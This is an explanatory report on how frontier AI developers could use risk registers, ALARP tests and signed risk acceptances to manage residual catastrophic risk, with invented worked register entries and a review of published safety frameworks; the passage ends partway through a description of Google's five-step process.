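# Risk registers and signed risk acceptance at AI developers: who answers for residual catastrophic risk

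## Residual risk and how it is managed: the basic terms

A risk register is an organisation's record of the risks it knows about. For each risk, it lists the person responsible, the safeguards in place, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once those safeguards are working. In a signed risk acceptance, someone with the authority to decide states in writing that the organisation will proceed despite the residual risk, gives reasons, and signs. Both practices come from older hazardous fields. They now matter for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their residual risk may include catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic loss.

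Much of the vocabulary comes from two documents. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, is the International Organization for Standardization's general guidance for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO notes that companies cannot be certified to it. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is narrower and covers harm to people, property and the environment.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own and the effect can be positive. Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The Guide 51 definition suits catastrophic risk better, since most of the people who would die have no part in setting a developer's objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also gives Guide 51 priority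 for the content, though it takes the sequence of steps from ISO 31000.

### The risk management cycle

Take a landlord who lets a flat with a gas boiler. Before inspecting anything, the landlord decides how much risk to a tenant is too much. ISO wants organisations to set such criteria at the start, and the reason is easy to see: someone who sets the bar after measuring the risk can always put it just above the measurement. (ISO also lets organisations amend their criteria later, which is sensible, but it does give a determined landlord a way out.)

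Risk tolerance is the most risk the landlord says he will run, for example a one-in-a-million chance each year that the boiler kills a tenant. An acceptance criterion is the test, fixed beforehand, that the remaining risk must pass. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance by inspecting a boiler, so in practice the test is a proxy, such as whether an engineer has passed the boiler this year and the alarm works. Passing the proxy does not by itself show that the risk is within the tolerance, and this is much harder to establish for AI models than for boilers.

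The landlord then identifies what could go wrong. Gas can leak and explode, and a faulty boiler can give off carbon monoxide. ISO/IEC expect this search to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the landlord should also consider that a tenant might tape over a draughty air vent.

Analysis means estimating the size of each of these. In Guide 51 the probability of harm depends on who is exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the harm. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so a sleeping tenant has very little chance of avoiding harm. The landlord could take an initial figure from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It puts the yearly risk of death from gas at 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over the population of Great Britain in the late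 1990s. The average is a poor guide to one neglected boiler, but it is a starting point, and analysts of catastrophic AI risk have no comparable figure.

Inherent risk is the size of a risk before accounting for safeguards. ISO's vocabulary of risk terms, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), does not define the term. Anyone who quotes an inherent risk should therefore say which safeguards they left out.

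Evaluation compares the analysed risk with the criteria. If the boiler's risk does not meet them, the landlord has to treat it. ISO/IEC put a safer design first (electric heating), then protective devices (an automatic shut-off, an alarm), and only then information for the user (a notice about the vent). Design comes first because built-in protection tends to keep working, whereas devices can fail, and people can bypass them or ignore notices.

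Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. The landlord compares it with the criterion and treats the boiler again if the risk still doesn't meet it. The ISO vocabulary notes that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. A figure for residual risk covers only the known part, and for a new technology the unknown part may well be larger.

The last step is review. The landlord has the boiler checked every year, and again when a new tenant moves in or engineers discover a new fault in that model. ISO describes the whole process as iterative, so a decision to accept a residual risk holds only until the next review.

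### Avoid, reduce, transfer, accept

ISO 31000 lists seven ways to treat a risk, which practitioners usually condense to four. The landlord can avoid the risk by removing the boiler, reduce it with an alarm, transfer it by buying insurance, or accept it. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists almost the same set in its keywords. An AI developer can likewise decline to train a model, add safeguards, insure itself, or go ahead and accept the remaining risk.

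The short list omits ISO's option of taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity. A company does this when it trains a more capable model. Under the four headings, its decision counts as acceptance, which makes it sound more passive than it is.

ISO's vocabulary defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". By that definition, a landlord who has never thought about carbon monoxide has not accepted the risk of it, even though his tenant is exposed to it.

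Transfer works as long as someone can pay. The landlord's insurer collects premiums on thousands of flats, expects few of them to burn in any one year, and covers those that do. This depends on losses that mostly come one at a time and are each small beside the insurer's funds. A catastrophe could break both conditions. Write L for the loss, C for the most the insurer will pay, and A for everything the developer owns. Once the developer is bankrupt there is nothing more to claim, so the victims are left with

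L − C − A.

If a developer with $10 billion of insurance and $200 billion in assets caused a $1 trillion loss (figures invented for illustration), the victims would bear $790 billion of it. A larger policy would reduce that amount only until the insurer and its own insurers ran out of money. Even full payment would compensate survivors and heirs but would not prevent any deaths. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both transfer and acceptance from what they call mitigation because neither reduces harm by itself. The uncovered part of a "transferred" catastrophe is a risk accepted by someone other than the people who bear it.

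### As low as reasonably practicable

Risk reduction can go on for a long time, so someone has to decide when to stop. British regulators use the test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It is part of a three-region scheme that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had already set out in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH is the British regime for major accident hazards).

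| Region | What it means | Guideline for a person's yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ruled out whatever the benefits, save for exceptional reasons | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk |
| Tolerable | People may run it for its benefits, if it is ALARP and under periodic review | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Small enough that the regulator usually asks for nothing more | Below 1 in a million |

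HSE calls these figures guidelines to interpret with common sense. Under a separate guideline, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE also holds that some consequences are too extreme to allow however unlikely they are, a limit that a pure cost-benefit analysis would not include. The scheme is still in force. HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors in June 2025, but said it did not intend to change the principles of the three-region framework.

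In the middle region, the owner must adopt any further safeguard that is "reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner is presumed to adopt the safeguard unless they can show that the sacrifice in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1 million is obviously too much to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

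The gap between this test and ordinary cost-benefit analysis shows up in a worked case. Say a shut-off valve costs the landlord £100 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a death in the flat from 30 in a million to 10 in a million. If we value a prevented death at £2 million, purely for illustration, the benefit is

(30 − 10) / 1,000,000 × £2,000,000 = £40 a year.

The valve fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it costs £100 and the benefit is worth £40. Under ALARP the landlord must fit it unless a cost of two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE gives no fixed ratio, and allows costs to exceed benefits by more when the initial risk is larger.

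HSE inspectors usually skip this arithmetic and compare what the owner has done with established good practice. New technology often has none, so HSE then weighs risk against sacrifice from first principles. Frontier AI is in that position, and estimates of its risk are very uncertain.

ISO/IEC treат "tolerable" and "acceptable" risk as synonyms, but the British Ministry of Defence's *ALARP & Tolerability Criteria* (2013) distinguishes them. It defines an acceptable risk as one that society will take as it is, and a tolerable risk as one that people put up with for its benefits, keep under review, and reduce further when they can. The decision called "risk acceptance" covers both. A manager who signs for a risk may therefore only be tolerating it, and in that case must keep reviewing it and reduce it further when possible.

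### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and safety cases

AI developers have added their own terms to this vocabulary. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A couple of companies published early versions in 2023, and the practice spread with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish such frameworks and to state the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. This category of intolerable risk resembles the top region of HSE's scheme, but the commitments don't include HSE's numbers.

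Many frameworks express these thresholds as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests the model to find out whether it has reached the threshold.

Such a threshold measures hazard, because it measures what a model can do. HSE uses the example of water on a staircase: the water is a hazard, and the risk is the likelihood that someone slips on it, together with how badly they are hurt. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology gets the same test score whether ten vetted researchers use it on a secured network or anyone can download it and strip out its safeguards, but the risk is much greater in the second case. Risk can also rise while the score stays the same, because thieves copy the model or more people look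 for ways to misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on prompting, connected tools and other context, so the same model's score can also vary.

There is a decent practical argument for using capability thresholds anyway, because testers can evaluate a model's capabilities, whereas nobody can observe the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic. The threshold is a proxy for risk. Crossing it triggers safeguards, but someone still has to judge the risk that remains after they are in place.

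One way to make that judgement is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author starts from a claim, such as "releasing this model to paying customers does not raise the risk of a biological attack above the agreed limit", and breaks it into smaller claims about what the model can do, who can access it and how often the safeguards fail. The author then gives evidence for each smaller claim. This lets a reader challenge a particular step, which is hard to do when a developer only states that a model is safe.

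### The size of the risk under discussion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms.

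The average expert put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments carry on as they are. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. It fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. The estimates without and with these countermeasures correspond only loosely to inherent and residual risk, because the higher figures already assume today's safeguards.

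A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 1 in 50. That is a hundred times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people, and it is for a far larger harm. The comparison is rough, because HSE's limit applies to a single industrial site, while the survey covers everything anyone does with AI, and a purely financial loss can count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also say that many risk-governance frameworks would class 10% over five years as intolerable.

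The 10% is uncertain because it, like the survey's other figures, is an average of subjective beliefs. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Some of them volunteered, and people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though with a stricter definition of catastrophe, in one case around 800 million deaths. The top of that range is still above 1 in 5,000 a year. The survey did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and adding the 24 figures would not give it, because the risks are probably correlated.

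The experts also rated who is responsible for dealing with these risks and who is vulnerable to them. They gave developers of general-purpose AI 4 to 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and scored governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. Members of the public who are affected by AI scored 2 to 3 for responsibility on most risks, but 4 to 5 for vulnerability on nearly all, and they cannot opt out of the risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, none of them may end up taking it.

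## What a risk register for catastrophic AI risk records

A register can help when many people share responsibility for a risk, because each entry has to carry someone's name. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe what such a register could look like at an AI developer, borrowing from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how developers manage risk. Their register is an internal document that staff keep up to date throughout the risk management process, and any employee can use it to look up the status of a risk.

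### The six fields

The first field names the risk owner, the person who must make sure the company manages the risk. Few developers had designated risk owners by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers. Only Microsoft's explicitly designated risk owners, and nine of the 12 scored 25% or less on this point.

The second field records the inherent and residual levels of the risk for the company's riskiest model. This keeps the entry short but leaves open which model is the riskiest. The newest model may have the highest inherent risk but also the best safeguards, so an older, less closely watched model could have a higher residual risk.

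The third field records key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the risk, each with a threshold. The most important one for a developer is the model's capability, measured against a capability threshold. Campos and colleagues also want developers to track signals from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models.

The fourth field records the state of the safeguards and the key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. Some indicators cover containment, meaning how hard the model is to steal. Others cover deployment, such as the number of jailbroken interactions each month (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). Campos and colleagues add another kind for models already capable of serious harm, where the developer needs positive evidence that the model won't cause it. They say that as of early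 2025 nobody had shown how to provide strong evidence of this for large language models.

The fifth field links the two sets of indicators. It shows how strong the safeguards must be at each level of capability, and how much residual risk to expect. The sixth is an action plan with deadlines, resources and the people responsible.

Most of the difficulty is in the fifth field. Write k for the model's capability, s for the strength of the safeguards, R(k, s) for the residual risk they produce together, and T for the tolerance. The developer has to keep

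R(k, s) ≤ T.

Any two of k, s and T determine the limit on the third. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they can vary only capability. If the safeguards can't reach the required strength, development has to stop until they do.

To estimate R, the developer breaks a scenario into steps and asks experts how much the model would help with each. Campos and colleagues suggest asking which hacking tasks a model would have to solve before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then form a benchmark whose scores can be linked to real-world risk. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, needs a certain level of security against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.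 They concede that such links are hard to establish with current methods, which matters because an error in the fifth field carries over into the residual risk.

Ziosi and colleagues also want the register to document the scope and assumptions behind the list of risks, the methods staff used to find those risks, and every change over time. The change history may be the most useful of these. If someone lowered an estimate from 1.3% to 0.9% in the week before a launch, a reader would want to know who did it and what new evidence they had.

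### A field for the acceptance decision

None of the six fields records a decision to accept the residual risk. This fits the process Campos and colleagues designed, in which the company sets its risk tolerance beforehand and then compares the residual risk with it. That comparison determines whether the risk is acceptable, so a signature would not change the result.

Developers can only estimate residual risk, usually with a wide range, so someone has to decide whether to rely on the estimate. That person also has to decide whether a risk within the tolerance needs reducing further, as the ALARP test requires. If the register has no place for these decisions, it is easy for nobody to make them.

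An acceptance field would name the accepting authority and the date. It would also preserve the risk estimate and its range on that date, so that a later revision couldn't change what the person had agreed to. The reasons for acceptance should cover any further safeguard the authority turned down; otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the company considered one. Conditions would limit the acceptance, for example to a model that customers reach only through a monitored service.

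Finally, the acceptance needs an expiry. A calendar date alone isn't enough for AI, because a developer may replace the model long before that date. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat any change in the underlying model's version as a reason to validate an AI agent again. A risk acceptance could likewise expire when the model version changes. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

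### Four roles

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant. The head of that product owns the risk that criminals will use it for cyberattacks. An engineer runs one of the safeguards, a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack. The chief risk officer manages the process and challenges the estimates, but the accepting authority, here the chief executive, decides whether the company may run the risk that remains.

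Campos and colleagues say the chief risk officer must not own risks or make decisions about them, because senior managers need someone to push back when deadlines and performance targets start to take priority over safety. But they do not separate the risk owner from the accepting authority, since they describe senior managers as both responsible for specific risks and in charge of the decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, likewise has the risk owner, or "duty holder", decide whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it.

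There is a decent case for letting a risk's owner also accept it, since the owner knows the risk better than anyone above them and couldn't later say that someone else approved it. But an owner such as the head of product also has a launch date to meet. Suppose the residual risk is estimated at 1.1% against a tolerance of 1%. An owner who can also accept the risk may commission a second estimate, get 0.9%, and sign. If a separate authority has to accept the risk, the owner must show them both figures and explain why the lower one is right. This helps only if the authority is under less pressure to launch than the owner, which may not be true of a chief executive.

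If the engineer who runs the filter also owns the risk, they will probably test the filter against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. It will do well on those tests, so even an honest engineer can report a badly wrong figure.

A chief risk officer who also accepts risks has to criticise decisions they signed themselves. This gives them a reason to interpret new evidence in favour of those decisions, and it leaves the company without the senior person whose job was to object. Published rules don't always make clear which role someone holds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, could not establish whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer owned AI risks or only advised on them.

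Separating the roles slows decisions, and an authority far from the work may sign for a risk they don't understand. A small developer may not have four suitable people. If it can separate only one pair of roles, it should probably make sure that the person who accepts the risk did not produce the estimate.

### One entry worked through

The entry below is invented, and it follows the form of the example in Campos and colleagues with an acceptance field added.

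| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals use the coding assistant in a cyberattack that causes more than $500 million of damage |
| Risk owner | Head of the coding product |
| Inherent risk | 4% a year |
| Key risk indicator | Score on a hacking benchmark, with a threshold of 60% |
| Key control indicator | Share of such attacks that the safeguards would stop, estimated at 80% |
| Residual risk | 0.8% a year, against a tolerance of 1% |
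| Link between the indicators | At a benchmark score of 60%, the safeguards must stop at least 75% |
| Action plan | An outside team attacks the safeguards within three months |
| Acceptance | Chief executive, 3 March: accepts 0.8% (range 0.4% to 1.6%) for monitored access only, with reasons attached. Lapses after six months or with a new model version |

The residual risk is the inherent risk multiplied by the share of attacks that get through:

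4% × (1 − 0.80) = 0.8%.

This is below the tolerance, so the entry passes. If the safeguards stop only 60% of attacks, the result is

4% × (1 − 0.60) = 1.6%,

and the entry fails. The dividing line is at 75%, where exactly 1% remains. Someone who thought 80% and 60% equally likely would expect a residual risk of 1.2%, which is also a fail. So the chief executive in the table has accepted a risk whose central estimate meets the tolerance but whose range extends well beyond it. That may or may not be reasonable, but at least a reader can see that it happened.

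The inherent risk in this entry is also uncertain. If it is 6% instead of 4%, safeguards that stop 80% of attacks leave a residual risk of 1.2% instead of 0.8%. The residual risk rises by the same amount if the inherent risk stays at 4% but the safeguards stop only 70% of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes early attempts to model residual risk by starting from an unmitigated baseline and varying the inputs to find which matter most.

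The 80% is also easy to misread. It refers to attacks that would otherwise have caused $500 million of damage. A filter that blocks 80% of test prompts is a different and much weaker thing, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of getting through, someone who makes five attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

In practice, the attempts won't be independent, and a developer may ban the user after the second one. Even so, the developer can't record a filter's success rate on single prompts as the share of attacks it stops.

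Combining safeguards raises a similar problem. Suppose a filter and a monitoring team each stop 80% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 4% of attacks get past both, and the residual risk falls to 0.16%. If the attacks that get past the filter also get past the team, 20% still succeed and the second safeguard has added nothing. Testing each safeguard separately can't distinguish these cases. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards both individually and together, and that combined tests can reveal weaknesses in components that work properly on their own. It also warns that safeguards can weaken after release as attackers find new ways around them, which is another reason to give a risk acceptance an expiry date.

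For some harms the type of safeguard matters as well. Once thieves have copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), discovering the theft a day later does not undo it. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their formal model, no amount of review or reversibility can make up for missing prevention when a potential harm is both irreversible and large enough. They assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so the result does not apply where a human reviewer can step in beforehand.

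### Five passing entries

Now suppose the register has five entries like this one, each with a residual risk of 0.8% a year and each within its tolerance of 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵ ≈ 3.9%.

Every owner has met their target, but the company's combined risk is 3.9% a year, or about 18% over five years. The annual figure is nearly four times the company's limit for any single entry. Nobody has accepted this combined risk because no entry in the register records it.

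Positive correlation between the catastrophes lowers this total, the chance of at least one in a year, but raises the chance of having several at once. The total would be 0.8% if all five always happened together and 4% if no two could happen in the same year.

A middle case shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a shared flaw, such as a jailbreak that defeats every filter the company has, has a 0.5% chance each year of triggering all five risks. Each risk also has about a 0.3% chance of happening for other reasons, so each entry still shows roughly 0.8%.

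| | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of all five in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 3.9% | About 1 in 30 billion |
| Shared flaw | 2.0% | About 1 in 200 |
| Always together | 0.8% | 1 in 125 |

Every row has the same average of 0.04 catastrophes a year. Correlation therefore makes things worse only if five simultaneous disasters do more than five times the harm of one. They might well, because hospitals, insurers and security teams can only handle so much at a time.

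When a firm runs many AI agents on one base model, Nagaraj and Lee set the correlation between the agents at roughly 1 and give the firm no credit for spreading its risk. This is a cautious convention, not a measurement, and the numbers in their paper are illustrative. The same convention seems sensible for a developer's risk register, at least where several entries rely on the same filter.

Errors in the estimates can also be correlated, even when the catastrophes are independent. Suppose the same team produced the 80% figure for all five entries, using the same method, and the true figure is 60%. Then every residual risk is 1.6% instead of 0.8%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.7% a year instead of 3.9%. Readers of a register with many rows may therefore mistake a single repeated judgement for many separate ones.

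### Risk budgets

One response is to set a risk tolerance for the whole company first, then divide it among the different risks. Campos and colleagues call this a risk "budget". With advice from experts, the developer can allocate more of the budget to the capabilities it cares about most. A company that wants a very good coding model might give cyber risk a large share, and would then have to keep the other risks lower.

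If five independent risks share a total budget of 1% equally, each gets about 0.2%. The safeguards for the cyber entry, which has an inherent risk of 4%, would then have to stop 95% of attacks instead of 75%. A company's claimed tolerance of 1% may therefore be fairly demanding if it covers all the company's risks together, or fairly loose if it applies to each risk separately.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, give a more formal version. They define risk as expected harm, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability and added up. They then split the budget B of an AI system among its datasets (D), its hardware (H) and its models (M):

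B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M).

The total risk must not exceed B, and each part must also stay within its own share. The separate limits are stricter than a single total because a team that exceeds its share can't use what another team has left over. Any excess therefore shows up at once, but teams have somewhat less flexibility. Banerjee and Raju note that the split is a working convention, since the three parts interact and nobody can observe their risks directly.

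The expected harms of different risks can be added together even if the risks are correlated. But expected harm hides the size of the possible loss, which is what makes a risk catastrophic. A 1% chance of losing $500 million has an expected loss of $5 million, and so does a 0.0005% chance of losing $1 trillion. A large developer could pay for the first loss itself, but most of the second would fall on other people.

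One company's risk budget is also a poor measure of the public's total exposure. If ten developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is about 9.6%. Campos and colleagues define tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept, and they argue that regulators should set it through a democratic process. Without such a limit, they want developers to set their own openly and consult the public.

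### Adding up unlike risks

The sums so far treat the five entries as risks of the same kind. A real register would contain cyberattacks that cost money, biological weapons that kill people, and perhaps election interference or loss of human control over an AI system. It isn't obvious what unit their total would be in.

The usual workaround is a common scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the survey by Saeri and colleagues, numbers the survey's severity levels from 1 to 5 and applies them to ten kinds of harm, from physical harm to loss of privacy. This works well enough in a survey meant to learn what experts worry about. But it doesn't show that a 5 for privacy is as bad as a 5 for deaths, or that a 4 and a 1 together equal a 5, and a developer that adds up such scores assumes something like this.

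Ziosi and colleagues treat how to assess several risks together as an open problem. Existing methods include a weighted sum of the risks, and a rule that accepts a new risk if the organisation has reduced other risks by at least as much. The second method could produce strange results. An AI developer might try to offset a higher chance of a pandemic with better protection from fraud. Ziosi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

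*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues against a single figure for the whole system because it hides how the risks differ and interact. It recommends grouping results by category while keeping the causal links visible. A register could keep separate totals for deaths and economic damage, each with its own limit, and exceeding either limit would stop the release. The register would then not have to put a price on lives, though whoever sets the limits is still judging how much each kind of harm matters.

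### Scoring grids

Many organisations don't use percentages. They score probability and severity in bands, multiply the two scores, and deal with the highest products first. Take an invented grid with three bands:

| Score | Chance in a year | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% to 1% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 3 | 10% to 100% | $1 billion to $10 billion |

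Risk A has a 1.1% chance of causing $110 million of damage. It falls in the middle band on both scales, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. Risk B has a 0.9% chance of causing $9 billion of damage and scores 1 × 3 = 3. A manager who follows the grid would deal with A first, even though B's expected loss is about $81 million, 67 times A's $1.2 million.

The error can be far larger if the top band has no upper limit, as is common. A 0.9% chance of causing $900 billion of damage would still score 3, although its expected loss is more than 6,000 times that of A. Narrower bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. The problem is worst for catastrophic risks, because they tend to combine a very low probability with a very high severity, and the scores understate how extreme both are.

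In 2008, Cox criticised grids of this kind for ranking risks wrongly. Ziosi and colleagues cite his work when they warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They also report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to express their estimates as scores or in a grid.

Grids are still quick to use and need no elaborate model, and they can rate harms, such as discrimination, that are hard to express as a probability of a given loss. A single figure for residual risk, such as 0.8%, can also give a false sense of precision, but a developer can show how unsure it is by writing 0.4% to 1.6% instead. A score of 3 covers everything in its band and doesn't show where in the band the risk might lie. A grid is probably good enough for deciding which risks to study first, but it is a poor basis for accepting one, because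 nobody can compare a score of 3 with a tolerance of 1% a year.

### Missing risks

Leaving a risk out of the register may be a more serious failure than mishandling one that is in it, because an omitted risk has no owner, no estimate and no effect on any total. To find missing risks, Campos and colleagues suggest that developers start from published lists and leave a risk out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. They also suggest paying people to attack the model without a fixed list of what to look for. Such a search could reveal, for example, that a model which learned little dangerous biology in training becomes helpful to an attacker who pastes a lot of it into a long prompt.

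Insurers face a related difficulty with terrorism because past losses are a poor guide to future ones. *Dark Speculation* (2025) opens with a 2024 request in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a bomb blast and the contamination that follows. A developer could likewise write a scenario that no register entry covers and ask each team what it would do. This can reveal gaps, but only ones that someone on the staff can imagine. An auditor can find others by comparing the register with incident logs.

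Companies also leave out risks they know about. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Maynard, compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. It calls a risk an "orphan" when a company's own framework excludes it, and gives persuasion as an example. In its first framework, in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded it on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version because it did not fit a framework for preventing severe harms, which OpenAI defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, which had no published thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI included a similar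 category, "harmful manipulation", in a document it wrote to meet new legal requirements.

Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Filtering by severity is defensible because a register of every risk would be useless. The other three filters are more worrying because they have little to do with how dangerous a risk is, and some of the worst possibilities, such as a gradual loss of human control, are also among the hardest to measure. A developer could reduce the damage by keeping a list of excluded risks, with the reason for each exclusion and the name of the person who approved it.

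Other risks are missed because each team thinks another is responsible for them. The security team may assume that the misuse team is watching for customers who use a model to steal credentials, while the misuse team regards credentials as a security matter. The same thing happens between companies. One firm supplies the model, another connects it to email and payment systems, and each firm's register covers only its own part. Ziosi and colleagues point out that no standard way exists to list such dependencies or to say who is responsible where systems meet, which creates blind spots. A register helps here only if somebody enters the risk before its ownership is settled, because an empty owner field is embarrassing and someone will usually do something about it. If the rules require an owner before a risk can be entered, risks that nobody has claimed are left out of the register.

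### Registers and false confidence

A common objection is that a register reassures managers more than it should. An entry that shows a residual risk of 0.8% looks settled, although the number may be little more than a guess that people have repeated in several meetings. Campos and colleagues explain that people at each level of management have an incentive to pass on good news, so only a small fraction of the relevant information reaches the top, and leaders can systematically underestimate risk. The people who filter this information also fill in the register. Campos and colleagues add that without regular independent checks, risk management can quickly become "purely performative". Ziosi and colleagues similarly say that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

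Nor does having a register prevent a disaster by itself. BP kept one for the Macondo oil well, which blew out in 2010.

Those who favour explicit records reply that going without them is usually worse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* holds that documenting each step of risk reduction gives developers evidence that they have considered their risks systematically, and lets other people see what they did and when. Other people can challenge a wrong figure in a register, but they cannot check a manager's private estimate that a model is fairly safe.

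These arguments don't rest on measurements. Settling the question would require comparing the risk run by similar projects with and without registers, but catastrophes are too rare to count. Near misses and cancelled launches would be easier to count. If a developer's models have improved rapidly for three years and no entry has ever failed, either the safeguards have kept pace remarkably well or people have been adjusting the estimates to fit. The register's change history should help to show which.

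## Who decides on residual risk under AI developers' published rules

A signature on a risk acceptance means little unless the signer has the authority to accept the risk. The best public evidence of who has that authority at AI developers is in their safety frameworks. Anthropic gives the decision on residual risk to its chief executive and a second officer, OpenAI to its chief executive or a delegate, and Google to a body that it doesn't name. None of the three sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, such as the 1% a year limit in the invented register entry.

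Anthropic doesn't mention a risk register in its policy, nor does OpenAI in its governance framework or Google in its account of its risk management process. Any of these companies may keep a register internally. They do publish some of what a register would contain, such as capability thresholds, descriptions of safeguards and, in Anthropic's case, goals with target dates.

### Google's five steps

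Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, sets out five steps, ending with a "risk acceptance determination".

In the first step, risk identification, staff look for ways a model could cause severe harm. Google currently focuses on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control.

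In the second step, the inherent risk assessment, staff test a new model against Google's capability thresholds before its first external release. "Critical" thresholds mark abilities that could lead to severe harm, and version 3.1 added lower "tracked" thresholds for significant but less extreme harm. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

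Google also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches a critical threshold. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and write a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If they judge that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical threshold, they may adjust the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the alert threshold was too cautious, but fixed criteria are supposed to prevent developers from moving a threshold after a model reaches it. Google doesn't name who has to approve the change.

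The third step is to apply safeguards that protect the model's weights from theft or limit what people can do with the model. In the fourth step, the residual risk assessment, staff test how well those safeguards work. If the model has reached a critical threshold, they also write a safety case.

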